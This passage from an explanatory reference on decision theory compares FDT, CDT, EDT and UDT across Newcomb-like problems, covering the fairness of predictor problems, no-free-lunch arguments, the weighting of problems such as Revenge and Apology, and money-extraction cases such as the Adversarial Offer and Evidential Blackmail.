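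But their other defence of Newcomb's problem was that anyone can get the million by *predictably* taking one box, which is also true here. The powerful agent could have refused to simulate the predictor, or ignored the result, in a way simple enough for the predictor to understand. Nobody in Discrimination has such an option. So if rewarding any predictable one-boxer is enough to make Newcomb's problem fair, this problem should be fair too. If instead a fair problem must treat all one-boxers alike, this one is unfair, and Newcomb's problem is fair only when the predictor can follow every agent's reasoning.

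The contributors disagree on this question. The contributor who defined three classes of fair problems for UDT says the problem fits none of them and doesn't seem fair in spirit, but leaves open whether someone could find a better class.

Another proposal is to consider a long series of such problems in which later players have more computing power and know how the earlier rounds went. The predictor is a "logical inductor", an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it learns. If an agent follows the same policy every round, the predictor eventually learns that policy, whatever the agent's code looks like. The outcome then depends only on the policy, so the problem looks fair. This seems reasonable for an agent who will play many times, but it doesn't help the agent with the very long calculation who plays once, because the predictor has had no chance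 to learn its policy.

A third contributor thinks a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and gives an example based on bargaining. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The UDT agent can fully simulate the human. The human knows little about UDT but has heard that it's a powerful predictor, and expects the agent to foresee a 9 and write 1. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, and the UDT agent gets $1.

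A much simpler program that always writes 5 would have done better than the UDT agent. If the human had known they were playing against that program, their best reply would have been 5, and the program would have got $5. The UDT agent gets $4 less because the human expects it to give in. The contributor finds it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. Leong replies that this is just what happens when an agent deals with other agents, and that a problem can be real and still be unfair.

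DP(FDT) also does better than one might expect if we judge fairness by realism. Another contributor to the discussion complains that some problems need physically impossible predictors, such as an Omega who never makes a mistake. DP(FDT) doesn't, because someone only has to compute what FDT permits. But it lacks a plausible reason for anyone to fill boxes this way.

The powerful agent also may not be making a mistake at all. In the formal models considered in orthonormal's post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* and its discussion, the agent and the predictor reason from different axioms, and the agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes, since it can't be sure that the predictor's conclusions are sound. The discussion still treats it as worrying that the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get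 nothing" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". Both statements are vacuously true if the agent never takes one box, so one might expect it to prove both or neither. Its choice therefore depends partly on which of them it happens to be able to prove.

Leong wants "fair" to pick out a class of problems in which one algorithm can get the best result every time. That is a sensible goal for a theory, but extensional problems as a whole aren't such a class. Fallenstein's theorem shows that no procedure that searches for proofs is best in all of them. The fair class would have to exclude some extensional problems, and which ones depends on which procedure you want to call optimal.

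Another contributor asks why anyone should exclude "agent simulates predictor" if a decision theory could handle it without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspects that doing well in such problems means doing badly in others. The contributor replies that one could combine two specialized theories into one that first identifies the kind of problem and then applies the theory suited to it. The combined theory might well improve on both, but Skalse's recipe would still produce a problem that penalizes it.

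## If every procedure fails somewhere, are all procedures equally good?

Procedures are not all equally good, even if each one fails somewhere. Skalse's recipe and Benja Fallenstein's theorem each produce at least one problem on which a given procedure does worse than some rival. The procedure's average performance also depends on how much it loses on such problems and how much weight each problem gets.

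A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* points out that every theory fails its own version of the ten-box problem but may or may not fail other problems, so one theory could still be better than the rest. We can check this on a small scale with Fallenstein's evil problems, which pay $2,000 for acting differently from a named procedure and $1,000 for acting the same way. Suppose four procedures each face all four of the evil problems built from them:

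| Procedure | Problem built from "always act 1" | Problem built from "always act 2" | Problem built from UDT with PA | Problem built from UDT with PA+2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act 1 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Always act 2 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| UDT with PA | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| UDT with PA+2 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |

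Every procedure gets the smaller amount in its own problem, but the totals differ by up to $2,000. The totals also depend on how much each problem counts. "Always act 2" ties for first place only because act 2 is the better act in three of the four problems. If the second problem counted three times, the two constant rules would tie at $9,000 and UDT with PA+2 would lead with $11,000.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

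In one famous result, all procedures perform equally well on average. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied methods that search for the highest or lowest value of a function by trying one input after another. They assumed finite sets of inputs and possible values, so there are finitely many functions. A method chooses each new input using the inputs and values it has already seen, and repeated inputs don't count.

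Let f be a function, m the number of inputs tried, and d a particular sequence of values that a method might find. For any two methods a₁ and a₂, the theorem states that

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible f and counts each one once. All methods therefore have the same average performance, on any measure that depends only on the values found. If you want the highest value, a method that climbs towards higher values does no better on average than one that heads downhill, or one that guesses at random.

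This happens because, across all possible functions, the values you have seen carry no information about the ones you haven't. Whatever a method has found so far, the next input it tries is equally likely to have any of the possible values.

The equal weighting matters a great deal. Wolpert and Macready say that the problems people face certainly won't all be equally likely, but that this alone doesn't justify choosing any particular method. You have to know how the probabilities are uneven and pick a method that suits them. Some uneven weightings also give the same result as the even one.

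Equal averages can also hide large differences. As they point out, one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it on many others, but never by much.

### Does the theorem apply to predictors?

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* uses no-free-lunch theorems to explain why it excludes two kinds of problem, those that deceive the agent and those that pay it according to its decision procedure. A small example shows the problem with deception. Suppose an agent chooses between two acts, each of which pays either $5 or $10, and we weight the four possible combinations of payoffs equally. The agent reads a description of the payoffs before choosing.

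| Procedure | Average if descriptions are accurate | Average if descriptions are unrelated to the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Take the act described as better | $8.75 | $7.50 |
| Always take act 1 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Take the act described as worse | $6.25 | $7.50 |

(If the description rates both acts the same, the first and third procedures take act 1.) In the last column, reading the description doesn't help and all procedures tie, as in Wolpert and Macready's theorem. When the descriptions are accurate, the procedures don't tie, even though every combination of payoffs still has the same weight. The methods in their theorem are not given the function in advance, whereas an agent in a decision problem normally knows the rules.

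Procedures also tie on average when a predictor pays according to the procedure used. Suppose it pays each procedure either nothing or $1,000,000. If we count every possible assignment of these amounts once, each procedure averages $500,000.

The analogy is much weaker for problems built from a named procedure. The agents in these problems have accurate information, and the payoffs depend only on acts. Wolpert and Macready start with a complete set of functions and run every method on all of them. Skalse instead starts with one procedure and tailors a single problem to it. This guarantees that the procedure loses once, but not that its wins and losses balance.

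Decision problems also can't all be weighted equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and zero weights would add up to zero. One commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* strongly believes that TDT would outperform CDT on most of the problems Omega could set. That may be true of the problems people have thought of so far, but "most" has no clear meaning for an infinite set without weights.

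### Revenge, Apology and the cancellation argument

Schwarz devised Newcomb's Revenge to answer an argument that one-boxers do better in expectation. According to that argument, being a one-boxer makes a difference only in Newcomb problems, where one-boxers are very likely to do better. Schwarz asked why it should make a difference only there. In Newcomb's Revenge, being disposed to one-box costs you a million dollars.

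*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that if you count Revenge, you should also count Newcomb's Apology, which pays for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem instead of two-boxing. The post gives each problem a weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and compares the theories by their weighted totals. These are its scores, with the simulated agent deceived in both Revenge and Apology:

| Problem | Weight | FDT agent | CDT agent |
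|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | n | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Revenge | r | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology | a | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Predictor who pays only CDT agents | c | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Predictor who pays only FDT agents | f | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Over Revenge and Apology together, each agent gets $1,002,000. Over the last two problems, each gets $1,000,000. Subtracting the CDT agent's weighted total from the FDT agent's gives

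FDT's lead = n × $999,000 + (a − r) × $1,000,000 + (f − c) × $1,000,000.

If the problems in each pair have equal weights, the last two terms are zero and the result depends only on Newcomb's problem. With a weight of 0.2 for each of the five problems, the FDT agent averages $600,400 and the CDT agent $400,600.

This is the opposite of the result in *Functional Decision Theory vs Causal Decision Theory*, where the CDT agent finished $1,000 ahead. That post paired Revenge with Newcomb's problem itself and left out Apology. Both posts use symmetry arguments, but with different problems as the mirror image of Revenge.

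Apology is a closer counterpart to Revenge than Newcomb's problem is. In both Revenge and Apology, the predictor pays for a choice in another problem, so reversing the reward turns one into the other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor pays for the choice the agent is making now, so reversing the reward produces a problem in which the predictor pays for two-boxing in that same problem, rather than Revenge.

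### Why paying for two-boxing on the spot doesn't cancel Newcomb's problem

With a perfect predictor, the totals over Newcomb's problem and this reversed version are:

| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Reversed problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Always takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
| CDT agent | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |
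| FDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $2,001,000 |

For the two constant rules, the gains and losses across Newcomb's problem and the reversed problem nearly cancel. They don't cancel for FDT and CDT, because the FDT agent reads each problem's rules and changes its choice accordingly. It beats CDT by $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and ties with it in the reversed one. In Revenge, the deceived instance of the FDT agent can't adjust its choice this way.

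A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Is causal decision theory plus self-modification enough?* argues that it's easy to write a program that takes one box, but hard to write one that does well both against predictors and in ordinary problems without them. If the boxes were just a natural feature of the landscape, a program that always took one box would leave $1,000 behind for no reason.

### Do Revenge and Apology deserve equal weight?

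*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* supports equal weights with an analogy. Suppose everyone except you is secretly controlled by a five-dimensional daemon that enjoys being tortured but pretends not to. Torture would then be fine. But nobody takes this into account, because it's no more likely than a daemon that hates torture and is also pretending. The two possibilities cancel, so we judge torture by the evidence we have about people.

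This is a reasonable way to treat possibilities when we have no evidence either way. But two problems can be mirror images on paper without being equally common. We also do have some evidence about what people and programs reward each other for, and a small imbalance can change the answer. Setting aside the predictors who pay by procedure, the formula gives:

| Weight of Newcomb's problem | Weight of Revenge | Weight of Apology | FDT's average lead |
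|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $333,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | $9,990 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −$10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −$500 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | $799,900 |

If Revenge and Apology have exactly equal weights, FDT leads no matter how rare Newcomb's problem is. But if Newcomb's problem has a weight of only 0.01, shifting half a percentage point from Apology to Revenge puts CDT ahead. So the cancellation argument is fairly robust if Newcomb's problem is common, but fragile if most of the weight is on deceptive predictors.

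Problems built from a named procedure are harder to pair so that the payoffs balance. DP(FDT) can be paired with the problem built from a CDT agent that acts on its tenth conclusion. Each agent gets $1,000 in its own problem and $2,000 in the other's, so both total $3,000. But drnickbone's Problem 1 doesn't balance this way. The CDT agent finishes $1,000 ahead of the TDT agent when Omega simulates a TDT agent, and the two tie when Omega simulates a CDT agent, so the CDT agent is $1,000 ahead over the pair.

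Adding one ordinary Newcomb's problem at equal weight would put the TDT agent $998,000 ahead. But that lead depends on the stakes. If box A held $999,999 in both versions of Problem 1, the CDT agent would finish $999 ahead over all three problems. Swapping the names of the theories doesn't guarantee that their results cancel, and someone still has to choose the stakes.

One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* doubts that weighting problems by their likelihood can justify preferring one procedure over another. The reader says humans are unlikely to meet these problems and can therefore ignore them. AI systems may well meet them, but the reader questions why an AI should assume that its beliefs about which problems are likely are accurate. The reader sees little point in trying to solve decision theory if it needs that assumption.

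That would be a serious problem for an agent trying to use the weights to make a choice. But the scoring argument requires the person comparing the theories, not the agent, to know how common each problem is. The FDT agent's deceived instance is wrong about its situation in both Revenge and Apology, and the scores already account for this. The person comparing the theories may still face the same difficulty, since they may have no better evidence than the agent.

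Others object to scoring theories by their totals. Bentham's Bulldog separates rational choices from beneficial dispositions and says that decision theory is only about the choices. A reader called this tendentious and accused him of trying to win the argument by definition. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* takes a middle position, that CDT is for finding the most rational act in a particular situation and FDT is for finding the most rational algorithm across all situations. On that view, the totals help compare algorithms, which would matter to someone deciding what kind of agent to build, but they don't show that a CDT agent made a mistake when it took both boxes.

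### Which predictors are we likely to meet?

At the end of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone asks whether Omegas, or things like them, are more likely to set Newcomb's problem and Prisoner's Dilemmas than problems aimed at TDT. One commenter thinks this is a better question than whether the problems are fair. Another says we can't use such problems to rank theories unless a particular version is especially likely to come up.

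Nobody has measured how common these predictors are, but we can ask what they would gain. The main realistic example in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* is Parfit's Hitchhiker. An agent is dying of thirst in the desert with no money, and a driver will take it to town only if she expects it to pay her once they arrive. An FDT agent pays, so a driver who can predict this rescues it. A CDT agent won't pay, because by then it's already safe. An EDT agent won't either, because in town it already knows that she rescued it, so paying would no longer be evidence of rescue. A driver who can predict this leaves both of them behind.

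Suppose the detour costs the driver $20 and the fare is $100. She makes $80 by rescuing someone who pays and loses $20 by rescuing someone who doesn't. She can stay in business if she rescues only the people she expects to pay, but if she rescues only those she expects *not* to pay, she loses $20 each time she is right. Similarly, an employer benefits from hiring people who won't slack off, and a shopkeeper from giving credit to people who will come back and pay.

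These predictors have an ordinary motive for rewarding people who can be trusted. The predictor in the original Newcomb's problem doesn't, since it gives away a million dollars and gets nothing back. So if Newcomb's problem deserves a large weight, it's because it represents cases like the hitchhiker's, not because anyone is likely to meet Omega. Apology also resembles some everyday cases. For example, a lender might trust you because of how you once treated a driver, even though you didn't know anyone would find out. It's harder to find an everyday case like Revenge, though a gang looking for a cheat might prefer someone who didn't pay the driver.

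This gives some support to FDT, but less than it seems to. One commenter argues that an FDT agent wouldn't pay a human driver, because the driver reads the agent's face rather than running its algorithm, so her prediction doesn't depend on FDT's output as the theory requires. When asked whether a human might still predict the agent fairly well, the commenter answers that accuracy isn't enough, but later concedes that FDT might pay if the beliefs the driver reads are themselves a consequence of FDT's output. If the commenter's first answer is right, FDT and CDT agents are both left in the desert, and the case gives FDT no advantage over CDT.

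Another reason the theories may recommend the same action in many everyday cases is that CDT can take into account the causal benefits of helping others. A commenter with a background in economics points out that people get satisfaction from helping and benefit from being seen to help. A CDT agent that expects to need credit next week has a good reason to pay the shopkeeper today.

Some predictors are also hostile. One commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* remarks that agents tend to face adversaries, not crazed benefactors, and that an accurate simulation of you is usually a great help to anyone who wants to scam you. An adversary who wants your money doesn't care which theory you follow, but may find it easier to study one widely used procedure than each agent separately.

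Another commenter imagines a stock-trading program with hundreds or thousands of near-identical copies running at once. The commenter says each copy needs to predict what the others will do, which is the kind of reasoning TDT is meant to handle. But an outsider could also obtain the program, run it to see what it will buy tomorrow, and buy first. The outsider would be simulating a named procedure, as Omega does in Problem 1, and would have an obvious financial reason to do it.

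So the weights may depend on which procedures people use. Nobody has much reason to design a problem around a rare procedure, but a very popular one might attract many such problems. If everyone adopted the theory with the highest total today, its total might fall. The commenter who preferred drnickbone's question about likelihood recommends against fixing a formal decision theory now for all our future decisions. We may later learn more about which problems we and our agents will face, and the commenter wants us and them to remain able to reconsider.

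## Does a penalized agent ever hand over its own money?

Almost every penalized agent so far has left with more money than it brought, and was penalized only in that a rival gained more. A predictor that could make agents lose their own money would be more worrying, because it might profit from their losses. A seller can make at least one version of CDT lose money in this way. The seller's offer fails against an FDT agent that understands it, though some FDT agents may not.

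### Three ways to end up behind

An agent can end up worse off than its rivals because:

- somebody takes something from it whatever it chooses (a charge);
- it fails to win money that others win (a missed prize);
- it chooses an option that loses money when it could have walked away with what it had (a voluntary loss).

The main constructions all involve charges or missed prizes:

| Construction | The penalized agent gets | A rival gets | Kind of harm |
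|---|---|---|---|
| Law against believing in FDT | Torture | Nothing | Charge |
| Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | Missed prize |
| Newcomb's Revenge, with a deceived simulation | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | Missed prize |
| Problem 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Missed prize |
| Ten boxes | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 | Missed prize |
| DP(FDT), from Skalse's recipe | $1,000 | $2,000 | Missed prize |
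| Fallenstein's evil problems | $1,000 | $2,000 | Missed prize |

A penalized agent can lose its own money if it has to pay an entry fee. Suppose everyone has to pay $1,500 to play DP(FDT). The FDT agent takes the $1,000 and ends up $500 poorer, while a CDT agent takes the $2,000 and ends up $500 richer. But if the FDT agent is allowed to decline the game, it will do so and lose nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make the same point about CDT in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent can work out that the opaque box will be empty, so it wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play. They wanted a case where the agent is free to leave but still loses money.

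### The Adversarial Offer

In the "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two closed boxes for sale at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both the buyer and the seller believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin or other source of chance that the seller can't predict.

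Whichever box the buyer picks, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted his choice and left that box empty. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. The buyer pays $1 for it, so on average he loses $0.25 and the seller gains $0.25.

A CDT agent may buy a box anyway. It treats the contents as already settled, so it values each box using the probability that it assigned to the box being full before considering its own choice. The seller leaves at most one box empty, so the two probabilities must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. That box looks worth at least $1.50, a profit of $0.50 or more. The buyer's beliefs about the prediction affect which box looks good, but they can't make both look bad:

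| What the buyer thinks the seller predicted | Apparent profit on box 1 | Apparent profit on box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 or box 2, equally likely | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Box 1 with probability 0.75, otherwise box 2 | −$0.25 | $1.25 |
| No purchase with probability 0.75, otherwise either box equally | $1.625 | $1.625 |

Once he has paid, the buyer knows which box he chose, and he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

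EDT and FDT agents both decline to buy. For an EDT agent, buying a box is evidence that the seller left it empty, so buying has an expected value of −$0.25, compared with $0 for declining. An FDT agent gets the same figures if the seller modelled its decision procedure, because box 1 would usually be empty if that procedure returned "box 1". However, if the seller correctly predicted that the agent would decline, both boxes are full and the agent misses a $2 profit.

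Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the offer so that the agent is certain to lose money. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent that expects to buy a box on Tuesday also expects to lose $0.25 on it, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

### Does CDT really recommend buying?

Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that this argument evaluates the boxes using the beliefs you had before deliberating. In the version of CDT he prefers, an option must still look best at the time of choice. Neither box passes, because once you settle on one, the other looks better. Declining fails too, because if you expect to decline, you should expect both boxes to be full. He concludes that you should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you make a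 profit on average and do better than an EDT agent.

If she *can* foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz says that not buying still seems better than buying, but that he could understand someone who thought rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. Elsewhere he suggests calling the version of CDT that uses earlier beliefs "strawman CDT", though a commenter says they have heard people defend it in conversation.

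Neal argues that in another unstable problem, a CDT agent would keep changing its mind until its final choice was effectively random, so forbidding the agent to randomize would forbid it to follow CDT. He suggests checking whether the same argument shows that nobody could set up the Adversarial Offer.

This defence works only if the buyer is very hard to predict, and a deterministic program isn't hard to predict if the seller has its code. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that even a slight predictive edge is enough if the seller adjusts the prize. If her predictions are right 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the box she predicts the buyer won't choose. A CDT agent then expects a profit of at least $0.01 from one of the boxes, while the seller makes about $0.01 on average. People are also somewhat predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly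 won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against human players.

They also describe a way to avoid the loss without taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent could consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set under which it does worst. For each box in the Adversarial Offer, at least one set makes it likely to be empty, so the agent declines. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every set. The Adversarial Offer is therefore a clearer objection to applying CDT with a single set of probabilities than to two-boxing.

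### EDT agents can lose money too

EDT avoids this trap but falls into others. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes "Evidential Blackmail", in which a researcher with access to a stock-trading agent's source code can perfectly predict what the agent will do. A scandal would cost the agent $150 million. The researcher asks for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Paying would not prevent a scandal.

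Once the request arrives, refusing would be evidence of a scandal, so an EDT agent pays. Suppose scandals occur 10% of the time. An agent that always pays loses $150 million in those cases and $100 million in the rest, or $105 million on average. An agent that always refuses loses only $15 million on average.

EDT agents may also pay to restrict their own later choices, much as the CDT agent pays the $0.20. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) discusses a two-step case of this kind by Ian Wells. Arif Ahmed objects that comparing EDT and CDT agents in this case is unfair, because they have different evidence at the first step about what they will do at the second. Weatherson answers that his objection would rule out Newcomb's problem too.

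Weatherson's own example avoids Ahmed's objection, but in it the EDT agent only gains less than it could have. The agent averages 42 units of value in a signalling game, while a follower of one version of CDT averages 127. No outcome in the game is below zero, so the EDT agent never loses anything it had.

### An attempted offer against FDT

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a reason to doubt that a problem built from FDT could be turned into an Adversarial Offer. Citing Skalse, they grant that any theory can earn less than another in a problem that rewards people for using the other theory, but they say this doesn't provide a general way to make an agent lose money voluntarily. In Skalse's recipe, payoffs depend on acts instead of theories, so it might do better. The attempt below to find out is this reference's own work.

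A seller offers a ticket for $1. The ticket pays $3 if FDT's output in this problem is "don't buy", and nothing if its output is "buy". Anyone may refuse the ticket and keep their dollar.

| FDT's output | The ticket pays | FDT agent's result | Result for a rival who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $0 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Don't buy | $3 | $0 | +$2 |

The FDT agent compares −$1 with $0 and declines, which makes the ticket worth $3. A CDT agent that works this out buys the ticket and makes $2. So the seller has penalized the FDT agent by $2 without getting its dollar. She has no business reason to make the offer, because she earns nothing from FDT agents and loses $2 to each CDT agent that buys. By contrast, the seller in the Adversarial Offer makes $250 on average from every thousand CDT buyers.

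Adding a second ticket doesn't help the seller against an FDT agent. In the Adversarial Offer, the second box ensures that a CDT agent always finds at least one box worth buying. With only one box, a CDT agent would decline if it was more than two-thirds sure that the seller expected it to buy. But an FDT agent evaluates each ticket by supposing that its own output is to buy that ticket, so every ticket looks bad.

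This holds for any price, any prize and any number of tickets. If refusing is worth exactly $0 and the agent correctly estimates what each output is worth on average, it won't choose an output worth less than $0. It might still lose money on a good gamble.

A private coin would even let the FDT agent make money. Suppose the seller runs FDT once to decide whether the ticket pays, and the real agent randomizes separately. If FDT buys with probability q, the agent averages q × (3 × (1 − q) − 1) dollars, which is highest at q = 1/3, at about $0.33. A rival who always buys averages $1, so the FDT agent still does worse.

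### When refusing isn't free

The argument assumes that refusing is free, that the agent has true beliefs about the set-up, and that it correctly understands what its own output implies. If the seller charges for refusing, the FDT agent will lose something:

| Charge for refusing | What FDT does | FDT agent's result | Best result for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Refuses | $0 | +$2 |
| $0.50 | Refuses | −$0.50 | +$2 |
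| $2 | Buys | −$1 | −$1 |

With a $0.50 charge, the agent misses the prize and also pays the charge. With a $2 charge, it buys a worthless ticket because that is its cheapest option. No other agent can do better in that case, so it loses money without being penalized.

Refusing must also leave the agent no worse off when we count from *before* the prediction. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the $100 that the FDT agent pays the driver is a voluntary loss if we count from its safe arrival in town, but it is the price of the rescue if we count from the desert.

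The most extreme example is "Bomb", which *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* quotes from a critique of FDT. The agent must take one of two open boxes. It can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will burn it to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who almost never errs put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one. FDT still recommends taking the left box, because agents who would do so almost never find a bomb in it.

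*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares this to ransomware. An extortionist who predicts that a company won't pay leaves it alone, but once in a trillion trillion times he gets it wrong, and the company suffers a large loss. The post describes that loss as the downside of a policy that benefits the company in all the other cases. Critics who consider only what happens after the agent sees the bomb will say that it chose to burn to death to save $100. The agent loses something under either option in Bomb, so the case doesn't contradict the argument about the ticket, but it shows how much an FDT agent may lose once the predictor has made a mistake.

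### When the agent misunderstands the offer

A seller who lies can easily take the dollar. If she says that the ticket pays $3 whatever FDT does, an FDT agent that trusts her buys it and gets nothing. An agent that assigns probability c to her claim and otherwise believes the true rule expects to gain 3c − 1 dollars by buying, so it buys whenever c is above 1/3. The same lie would work on CDT and EDT agents.

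The agent can also know the rule without realizing that the rule depends on its own decision. Suppose the ticket pays $3 if a certain ten-thousand-line program returns "don't buy", and the program always agrees with FDT. An agent that doesn't recognize this might give the program a 50% chance of returning "don't buy", whatever its own output. The ticket then looks worth $1.50, so the agent buys it for $1. The program also returns "buy", so the ticket pays nothing and the agent ends up $1 worse off than someone who never buys tickets.

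The outcome is less clear when the seller predicts without modelling the agent's procedure. Neal describes predictors who sort people into categories and rely on how others in each category have behaved. He thinks FDT might recommend the same choices as CDT against such a predictor, since the predictor doesn't model the agent's decision function. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* adopts the policy of following CDT when the predictor reads a gene. Its version of FDT starts from CDT's recommendation and departs from it only when the agent finds a process in the world that usefully mirrors its own decision.

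That policy would make the agent vulnerable to the Adversarial Offer. Suppose one form of a gene inclines buyers towards box 1 and the other towards box 2. The seller reads each buyer's gene, predicts their choice with 75% accuracy, and fills the box they are predicted not to choose. An agent that doesn't know which form it has and falls back on CDT thinks each box is 50% likely to be full. It therefore buys a box, expecting to make $0.50, but loses $0.25 on average.

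A defender of FDT could reply that a gene which settles the agent's choice between two equally good boxes is part of its decision procedure, so the agent's output *is* linked to the prediction. The agent would then decline. Neal considers a similar reply, in which FDT treats the agent's output as linked to the choices of earlier people in its category, and finds it "rather extravagant". An EDT agent declines whether or not the gene is part of its decision procedure, because buying either box is evidence that the box is empty. If the FDT agent instead chooses as CDT does, it ends up poorer than the EDT agent and poorer than it was before the offer.
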